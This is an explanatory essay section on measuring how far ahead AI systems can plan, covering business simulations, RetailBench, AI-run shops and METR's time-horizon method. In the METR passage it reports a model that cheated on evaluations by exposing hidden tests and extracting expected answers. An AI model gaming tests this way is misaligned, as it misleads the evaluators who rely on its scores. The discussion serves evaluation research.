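
### Back Bay Battery

Back Bay Battery, a simulation for business students, is closer to the baker's lease because some investments take years to pay off. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years, starting with about 80% of revenue from an established type of battery and the rest from a new type. In about the fourth year, foreign competition pushes down the price of the established type. Sales of the new type can then grow very quickly, but only if the player has already funded research on it for several years. A player who invests too much too early risks dismissal, because the board dismisses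 anyone who loses money three years in a row or badly misses sales forecasts.

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on the simulation, most in August 2025 and four in December. They compared the results with the first attempts of 249 students on a selective American MBA course, from five years between 2018 and 2025. The researchers changed the names of the company and its products so that the models wouldn't recognise the exercise. This seems to have worked. When asked directly, four of six models could explain how to win at Back Bay Battery, but none gave useful information about the renamed version.

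Results rose and then fell as models became more capable. Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. Several smaller or older models, including o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, beat the students' average, as did Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below that average, although they were stronger on most other tests. These four models made good profits from the established battery but neglected the new one. GPT-5 stopped research on the new battery "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

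Part of this decline depends on how the researchers kept score. They scaled each of three results from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best, then took the average:

score = (total profit + total revenue + final-year revenue from the new battery) / 3

A model that scores 1.0 for profit, 0.2 for revenue and 0 for the new battery gets 0.4 overall, while a more balanced one with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.6. The two revenue measures had a correlation of 0.76 among the models, so the score partly counts the same success twice. The researchers had not told the students or the models which result mattered most. If an owner wanted only to maximize profit within eight years, the newer models' strategy would look much better.

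Allen and McDonald anticipated this objection and told the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the lighter models had done without the hint, so misunderstanding the goal doesn't fully explain their failure. The hint made o3-mini do worse, because it overspent on the new battery and was dismissed early. Removing the risk of dismissal didn't change the overall pattern.

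The comparison with people is rougher. The students' course covered this kind of dilemma, which probably helped, but they worked at home for an hour or two with no grade at stake. Some of the later students may have used AI despite instructions not to. There seem to be no results yet for models released in 2026, and the ranking changed so much within a year that the newest models may not share GPT-5's weakness.

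### An AI chief executive in the car industry

An earlier experiment found a similar mixture of skill and short-sightedness. For *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs*, Mudassir, Munir and colleagues (2024) built a simulation of the American car industry. Players designed and priced cars year by year and tried to raise the company's value without losing the confidence of a virtual board. Between February and July 2024, 344 people played, some of them students and the others senior executives at a South Asian bank. GPT-4o played as the AI chief executive.

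GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, including market share and profit. But the simulation included sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand like the one during the COVID-19 pandemic. GPT-4o had optimised its company for the conditions before the shock, and the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. The researchers thought these students survived longer because they avoided large commitments and kept less stock, which cost them some profit in good years.

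This is weak evidence about how often people beat AI after a shock. The researchers compared one model with the top few of several hundred people, and some of those few may have kept little stock through luck or timidity rather than foresight. The bank's executives also had no particular expertise in cars. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and no one appears to have published a test of a newer model in the same simulation.

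The result points to a problem with judging managers by their profits. If a shock comes once in ten years, a manager who prepares for it will probably look worse than one who doesn't for most of that time. A one-year test has a 90% chance of favoring the manager who didn't prepare. Test designers can compensate by making shocks more frequent than in real life, but a model may then score well only because it prepares for a shock in every test.

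### RetailBench

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with changing demand. It bases products, prices and customer numbers on records from a real supermarket chain. The store can choose from 96 products, each with five possible suppliers whose prices and quality change over time. News events alter demand or costs, and poor-quality goods lead to returns and bad reviews that reduce later sales. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash, pays 600 a day in rent and tries to keep the store going for 180 days.

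| Model | Days survived | Final net worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 |
| Qwen3.5 | 71 | 1,183 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 |
| Rule with access to hidden information | 180 | 131,510 |

These are each model's best runs, so typical results were probably worse. Even in its best run, GPT-5.5 finished with less money than it started with. The starting cash would cover 50 days' rent with no sales, so four of the seven models lasted only slightly longer than an owner who did nothing would have.

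The rule in the last row is a very high standard because it uses facts about the simulation that the models have to infer. The models' specific mistakes are more informative than their results relative to this rule. They chose the cheapest supplier 56% of the time and the best one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from picking at random among five. A supplier's price is visible immediately, but its quality shows up later in returns and reviews. The models also attended to at most eight products a day on average, although the stronger ones were selling more than 30.

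Giving strategy and daily work to different parts of an agent might help with this. An earlier version of RetailBench proposed a framework that did so, letting strategy change on a different timescale from daily actions. The current version includes a similar method, Plan-and-Act, in which one step makes a plan and another carries it out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 had their best runs with this method, while other models did best with methods that don't separate planning from execution. Because Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best run, the results don't show how much the separation helps on average.

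No people ran the simulated supermarket, so RetailBench can't show whether the models are worse than human managers. The beer game suggests that people might also struggle with late deliveries and 96 products. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or other models from later in 2026.

### AI managers in real shops

Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in company offices, and its staff would restock them or help with orders for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Real customers exploited the agents in ways a simulation might leave out. Employees at Anthropic's office talked the agent there into steep discounts, and it lost money at first, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

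In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent that uses Anthropic's Claude. The company gave Luna a budget of $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and schedules the staff. After five months, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI itself had cost Andon Labs about another $20,000. Revenue came to roughly $130 a day, compared with the $500 or so a day that Luna had estimated it needed to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

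The size of the loss is uncertain. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months, which conflicts with the reported balance of more than $60,000 a month later. A reporter may have confused money lost with money remaining. Rent alone would have been $37,500 over five months, and the shop also had to pay for stock and two or three employees, so the reported balance may not reflect every cost.

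Some of Luna's mistakes would be obvious to most shopkeepers. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written.

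People do much of the work that keeps the shop running. Andon Labs employs the staff and has stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law. The company also approves significant purchases, according to Moneywise. One employee told the New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" more than usual. The shop's results therefore depend on both Luna and the people who correct it, much as Waymo's crash rates depend partly on its remote staff.

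A café in Stockholm has had similar trouble under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and supplier accounts competently. But it ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others, and it bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. Andon Labs thinks that earlier orders had dropped out of the text Mona could process at one time. Mona sometimes gave no weight to orders it had already placed, which is a more extreme form of the beer game players' mistake of giving such orders too little weight.

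*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November, after seven months, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the AI cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. Andon Labs has since begun letting AI systems invent and run their own small businesses online. In early results from its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, one business that offered same-day printing of funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

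No person ran a matching business for comparison, and many new shops lose money in their first year, so the losses alone don't show that a person would have done better with the same premises and budget. Mona's and Luna's memory lapses are stronger evidence of a weakness, because a person with an order book would avoid most of them. Better record-keeping might fix these lapses without any improvement in strategic judgement.

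In San Francisco, people also made the decision with the longest horizon. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month before handing the shop to Luna, and it plans to run the experiment for the full term. Even if Luna is running the shop very well by 2029, the experiment won't show whether Luna would have chosen to rent it.

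## How to measure the horizon at which performance fails

To find the horizon at which an AI system's decisions stop being good, researchers need many comparable decisions with different horizons and a way to score them all. Three years of accounts from a single shop, for example, aren't enough to show how far ahead its manager can plan. The best-known attempt to measure an AI system's horizon is METR's, although it estimates task length.

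### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 software engineering and research tasks, which METR later expanded to 228. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one programmer finishes in 2 hours and another in 8 counts as a 4-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software checks the results.

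METR assumes that the agent's chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises, following a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's general ability, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. METR picks the values that best fit the agent's successes and failures. Suppose that for some agent α is 4.2 and β is 0.7, with t in minutes:

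| Human time | α − β × log₂(t) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.8 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −1.4 | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes | −2.8 | 6% |

The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 2^(α/β) = 2⁶ = 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β), or about 16 minutes, a quarter as long.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Predicting whether it will succeed at a new two-hour task therefore requires knowing more than the task's length.

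Equal steps on METR's scale also don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer ones to continue the pattern. Extending it to tasks that take a month or a year relies on an untested assumption.

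### Recent estimates and the 16-hour limit

In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By late February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half that, as she acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The table gives her figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's figures for the other models, with 95% confidence intervals.

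| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

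METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the main reason is that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Suppose an agent has an even chance of being able to do each of the five. More than a third of the time, it will manage at most one or at least four, so luck alone can make it look very weak or nearly perfect. Human times are also uncertain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

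Running the agent again on the same tasks adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The choice of tasks matters more. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

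The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a very wide interval because several informative long tasks were left without any data. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate more than twentyfold, while the estimate only tripled from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview.

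METR has also worked on harder tests. In April 2026, it published early results from MirrorCode, in which AI agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

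### Long tasks with short decision horizons

Even METR's longer tasks have very short decision horizons. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one that involves writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones. The human time for this task in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes, but the instructions run to 3,000 words and software can check the finished code immediately. MirrorCode's tasks are even longer, but the original program already defines what the new one should do.

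METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes its list of differences in *Against the METR graph*. Software scores every task, no other agents take part, and few tasks involve a scarce resource or a penalty for mistakes. The baker's lease differs on all four counts, since nobody can score it for years, a rival is watching, money is short, and she can't undo the lease once she signs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals in real workplaces can change during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded.

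METR's 2025 paper rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes and whether a mistake can be permanent. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and clean ones.

METR also compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges whether the work is good enough to use. In a 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to use. It often lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own.

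That model is old, but the gap hasn't closed. The November 2026 update includes tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are hard to reconcile unless a model can clear the bar without designing a useful test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

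### Comparisons at equal budgets

A time horizon relates an AI system's performance to the length of a task, but it doesn't show whether the system or a human expert would do better with the same resources. RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, allows that comparison. It contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR designed them so that most experts could make progress within eight hours. Solutions are scored on quality, not just marked pass or fail.

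Wijk and colleagues at METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts. When each side had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The crossover horizon, at which one side's advantage vanishes or reverses, was therefore between two and eight hours. But the 32 hours were split across several separate attempts, of which only the best counted, so the experts' lead didn't come from one long, continuous effort.

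No one seems to have published scores for the newest models at all three budgets, but METR made a similar comparison in 2026 using money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR applied this to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, to make the training 1% faster.

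Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of a person's work at METR's assumed rate. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates.

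Newer models may do better. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a training program using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. But the pilot compares two AI assistants and doesn't show when a person would overtake either of them.

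All these comparisons vary the effort put into a problem but keep the problem the same. To test long-horizon decisions, researchers have to vary how far ahead the decision-maker must look and how the world behaves in the meantime. Four measures would do this, and each needs a comparison that isolates one ability.

### Skill at each lead time

Forecasts at different lead times need a common standard, because some sets of questions are easier than others. A skill score provides one:

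S(h) = 1 − E(h) / E₀(h)

E(h) is the forecaster's average error at lead time h, such as the Brier score, and E₀(h) is the error of a simple baseline on the same questions. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who does no better than the baseline scores 0. Suppose an AI system and a person answer questions about shops in the baker's town, and the baseline always gives the historical frequency:

| Lead time | Baseline's Brier score | AI system's Brier score | Person's Brier score | AI system's skill | Person's skill |
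|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 6 months | 0.220 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.10 |

The system's Brier score improves between six months and two years only because the two-year questions are easier. By two years, its forecasts have no skill. The crossover horizon is six months, and the forecasts stop being useful somewhere between six months and two years.

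By the same calculation, the models' Freeciv forecasts in ForecastBench-Sim had an average skill of 0.18 at the shortest horizon and −0.06 at the longest, against a baseline of always answering 50%. A better baseline would lower these scores. Before seeing the results, testers should therefore choose the best simple rule for each lead time, such as "no change" for next week and the long-run average for next year.

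### The gain from planning and the drop in a reactive world

A system can do well over a simulated year just by making good decisions every week. To find out whether planning added anything, testers can run a second version of the system that considers only the next step, and compare how both versions stand at the end:

G = V(planning) − V(next step)

V is the average final result over many runs, and G is the gain from planning. The versions with and without planning need the same information, tools and forecasts. A language model told to ignore the future might plan anyway, so a safer method is to have the model predict next week's profit for each option and let ordinary software pick the option with the highest prediction.

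Testers can measure the effect of a reactive environment by running the same system in two versions of it:

D = V(non-reactive) − V(reactive)

In the bakery's case, the rival's prices would follow last year's record in one version and respond to the system's prices in the other. The rest of the simulation should be identical. Suppose the average profits over a year are:

| Version of the system | Rival's prices follow the record | Rival responds | Drop (D) |
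|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the year | £50,000 | £42,000 | £8,000 |
| Considers next week only | £49,000 | £30,000 | £19,000 |
| Gain from planning (G) | £1,000 | £12,000 | |

Planning barely helps while the rival follows a script, because nothing the system does this week changes the rival's prices next month. When the rival can respond, the version that considers only the next week keeps starting price wars, while the planning version mostly avoids them. A test with only the scripted rival would have missed nearly all of the planning version's advantage.

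Some of the drop would happen with any system, because a rival who fights back makes money harder to earn. Testers can allow for this by subtracting the drop of a reference player. On nuPlan's ordinary scenarios, for example, the imitation-trained Diffusion Planner lost 7.1 points when traffic could respond, while the rule-based PDM-Closed lost 0.7, so the excess drop was 6.4 points. The result still depends on how realistic the simulated responses are, and nuPlan's drivers are far more predictable than a competitor who wants the baker's customers.

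### Loss and recovery after a rule change

To test how a system copes with a regime change, someone has to change the rules during a run without telling it. Dynamic regret measures the cost:

R = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the system earns in week t, and r*ₜ is what the best decision under that week's rules would have earned on average. The sum runs from the change to the end of the test. Ordinary regret compares the system with the best single policy for the whole period, which can be too lenient when the rules change because that policy can't adapt.

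The total depends heavily on when the test stops, so it needs a second figure, the recovery time. This is the number of weeks until the weekly loss falls below some tolerance and stays there. Suppose a new tram stop moves the baker's customers from mornings to evenings, and two AI systems run the shop:

| Weeks after the change | System A's weekly loss | System B's weekly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £600 | £150 |
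| 2 | £400 | £150 |
| 3 | £150 | £150 |
| 4 | £20 | £150 |
| 5 to 20 | £0 | £150 |
| Total after 5 weeks | £1,170 | £750 |
| Total after 20 weeks | £1,170 | £3,000 |

With a tolerance of £50, A recovers in the fourth week and B never does. B may have lost less at first because it always bakes evenly through the day, which suits neither pattern of demand. B would rank higher than A in a five-week test but lower in a 20-week test.

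Testers should also include runs in which nothing changes. Otherwise, a system that abandons its strategy after every bad week would look adaptable. In the Freeciv tests, many models overreacted even to trivial events. Announcing the change in some runs is also useful. If A's losses disappear when it is told about the tram stop, it can adapt to the change but has difficulty noticing it on its own.

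Only a simulation, or something close to one, can supply r*ₜ, because nobody in a real town knows what the best possible bakery would have earned that week. A real-world test would have to compare the system with similar shops, which measures whether it adapts faster than other managers but not how far it falls short of the best response.

### What can distort the results

Long runs are expensive, so tests tend to have few of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d between two systems, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

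n = 16 × σ² / d²

independent runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. If yearly profits vary by £10,000 and the true difference is £5,000, that means 64 runs per system, compared with the five or six behind each Vending-Bench score.

Running many shops in the same simulated town doesn't solve the problem, because the same recession hits them all. If the results of any two shops have a correlation of 0.1, 100 shops provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Adding towns with recessions at different times, or with none, would help far more than adding shops.

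Long tests are especially prone to survivorship bias because failed runs drop out of the results before the test ends. If four of ten simulated shops go bankrupt and the other six end the year with £20,000 each, the survivors average £20,000, but all ten average £12,000, counting the bankrupt shops as £0. The survivors' average may even rise each month as the weakest shops drop out.

METR's human times have a version of this problem. The blog emptysqua.re points out that they include only successful attempts and that people who ran out of time after eight hours counted as failures. A task that half the people failed could therefore look short, which would make AI systems' horizons look shorter too.

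The AI models in that comparison had no time limit and a generous allowance of text, so the two sides didn't work under equal limits either. The software around a model can also change the estimate. When METR changed its testing software, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The intervals were wide enough for some of this to be chance, but METR found a statistically significant difference for o3 across tasks. A comparison between systems should use the same setup for both, or the best available setup for each.

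Equal information is harder to arrange than an equal budget. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster. Much of what the baker knows from years of watching her street isn't in her ledger. A test that gives her and an AI system only the ledger compares their reasoning, while one that also lets her use what she knows compares the decisions they would make in practice. Researchers need both comparisons to tell whether a person's lead comes from judgement or from information that someone could write down for the system.

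A human baseline also has to be good enough for the comparison to be informative. Witkin criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. Long business simulations often have even weaker baselines, with one inexperienced player or none. To test the lease decision fairly, researchers would recruit people who have opened several shops, let them practise with the simulation, and pay them according to how the business does at the end.

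A system can look far-sighted when it has only found a leaked answer. It may remember a historical crash from its training data, recognise a published simulation, or look for the hidden solution, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The best protection is to use new simulated worlds with randomly drawn rules, provided the system can't read their code. Testers can also ask the system beforehand what it knows about the exercise, as Allen and McDonald did with their disguised battery company.

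Finally, a system that forgets what it ordered last month can look like one that can't plan. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its earlier reasoning, which shows how much memory can matter. To tell these problems apart, testers can pause a run before an important decision, give a fresh copy of the system an accurate record of everything so far, and let both copies continue from that point. If the fresh copy does much better, the original had lost track of the facts. Better memory won't help if both copies make the same bad decision, such as signing a bad lease.

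## How to test a division of decisions between AI and people

If Barak and Edelman are right about diminishing returns, an all-AI firm should have little or no advantage over a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. Nobody seems to have compared two such firms, but researchers could do so in a simulation, where they can repeat the same ten years as often as they like.

### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

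Barak and Edelman describe two ways AI could help with strategy. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some, but a person decides and later judges the results. The adviser has to explain how each suggestion would improve something the person can understand, such as revenue. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive instead chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm sticks to it. Barak and Edelman compare this to sacrificing a queen in chess, which may make sense only to someone who can follow an enormous tree of possible replies. They see little or no evidence that such strategies would work in the real world, and they doubt company boards would trust them blindly.

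An AI adviser might predict that the baker's second branch will lose £10,000 in its first year but win a third of the street's trade. An AI chief executive might instead tell her to sign the lease, drop her best-selling loaf and open at noon, without giving any reasons she could check.

Comparing AI with unaided people would exaggerate the benefit of handing strategy to AI, because the people in charge will have AI tools too. Suppose a baker would make £40,000 a year without AI, an AI system in sole charge would make £55,000, and the baker with AI tools would make £54,000. The AI system would make £15,000 more than the unaided baker, but she could get £14,000 of that by using the tools herself, so replacing her would add only £1,000.

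Kosoy objected that people can't always tell a short-term AI system what they want. If the baker tells hers to keep customers happy, it might give away bread. The human-led firm could then lose because of poor instructions even if its strategy was good, so a useful experiment has to distinguish losses caused by poor instructions from losses caused by poor strategy.

Chess shows that the advantage of combining a person with an AI can be temporary. In the "advanced chess" tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would no longer contribute anything. A lack of tournaments is weaker evidence than a string of defeats would be, and chess has fixed rules and quick results, unlike long-term decisions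 in changing environments. Still, the example is a good reason to repeat any test of human and AI teams whenever much stronger models come out.

### Checking whether a strategy is purely long-term

Barak calls a strategy purely long-term if no combination of gains in short-term metrics can explain it. Selling at a loss to gain market share doesn't qualify, because market share rises within weeks.

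Researchers could apply the definition in a simulation that they can save and replay. They would first list metrics that a manager can read within a month. At each strategic decision they would save the game, try every option for a month and record the change (Δ) in each metric. They would then look for weights that give the option the AI system chose the highest score:

score = w₁ × Δcash + w₂ × Δmarket share + w₃ × Δrepeat customers

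Researchers would test the weights for the metrics on decisions they hadn't used to estimate them. If the system always has four options, random guessing would predict 25% of its choices. Suppose the weights predict 85%, and a second copy of the system makes the same choice as the first 88% of the time. The metrics then explain nearly everything about the strategy that isn't random. If the weights predict only 40%, something other than these metrics is guiding the choices.

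When an AI system passes over the option that scores highest on metrics people can see, the reason could be foresight or a consistent mistake. To find out which, researchers could build a simple manager that always picks the highest-scoring option, and run both to the end. If the AI system finishes with £50,000 and the simple manager with £48,000, the company could choose by those metrics and lose very little.

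This check can show that a strategy is not purely long-term, but it can't prove that one is, because someone may later find a metric that explains it. The result also depends heavily on which metrics are allowed. AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning can rise immediately after a good queen sacrifice. If a learned estimate like this counts as a short-term metric, hardly any good strategy is purely long-term. It seems better to allow only metrics that people can interpret, because the practical question is whether people can supervise the strategy.

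In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar (2026) argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable. In Barak's terms, that would turn long-term decisions into short-term ones. If this worked, AI could do more, but that would not show that it is good at decisions nobody can verify early.

### What happens when people and AI combine their judgement

The largest body of evidence predates today's models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

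When people were better alone, adding AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When AI was better alone, adding people made the results worse than AI's own (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite one research team that used the same experimental design for several tasks:

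| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Combining people and AI reduced performance when the task was to choose among set options (g = −0.27), but may have improved it when the task was to create something (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Strategy involves both kinds of task. For example, someone has to think of opening a second branch before anyone can decide whether to do it.

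There is very little evidence about the arrangement that Barak and Edelman recommend. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, ran a test closer to business. They took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Language models, 346 managers and three MBA-trained investors predicted which projects would raise the most. The table shows how well each predicted ranking matched the final ranking by money raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

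| Ranking | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and best investor, combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, combined | 0.77 |

Adding the best investor's judgement made the best model's ranking less accurate. A standard formula helps to explain why. If two rankings have correlations of a and b with the outcome and c with each other, their equal-weight average has a correlation of about

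(a + b) / √(2 × (1 + c))

With a = 0.74 and b = 0.45, this gives the observed 0.67 if c is about 0.58, the top of the range that Csaszar and colleagues report for agreement between investors and the leading models. With the best possible weights, the investor's ranking would count for only about 4% and would hardly improve the forecast. But if the investor had been just as accurate and had agreed less with Gemini (c = 0.2), the simple average would have reached 0.77. A less accurate person can therefore still improve a better AI system's forecast by knowing different things.

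The researchers averaged the rankings afterwards and nobody worked together, so the trial doesn't show that working together makes forecasts worse. They also compared the best of about 20 models with the best of only three investors, which favours AI, and the gap between those two could be chance (p = 0.063). Everyone worked from summaries that GPT-5 had written. The managers did much better at finding the projects that raised the most. Their top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, about as good as the picks of many of the models, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much.

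The projects closed within weeks, and the predictions couldn't affect them. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a person's final check makes a better AI system's choices worse. They say this may not hold over longer horizons or where the outcome depends on what the decision-maker does next, and both conditions apply to the baker's lease.

Live AI help didn't improve the foresight of managers under time pressure in a study by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, according to a summary by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division. The managers considered more factors when they had the help, but they also felt more overloaded and less responsible for the result.

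People did much better than AI agents in a simulation with a long series of decisions. For *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), two finance professionals with more than 8 and 14 years' experience managed a simulated company's money. Their company always survived, and they scored $152.2 million. The best AI agent scored $78.8 million, and its company survived 80% of the time. Two people are a tiny sample, and the best agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. But if people are better at this task, Vaccaro's results suggest that they would gain from AI help with it.

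### Google's 88% figure

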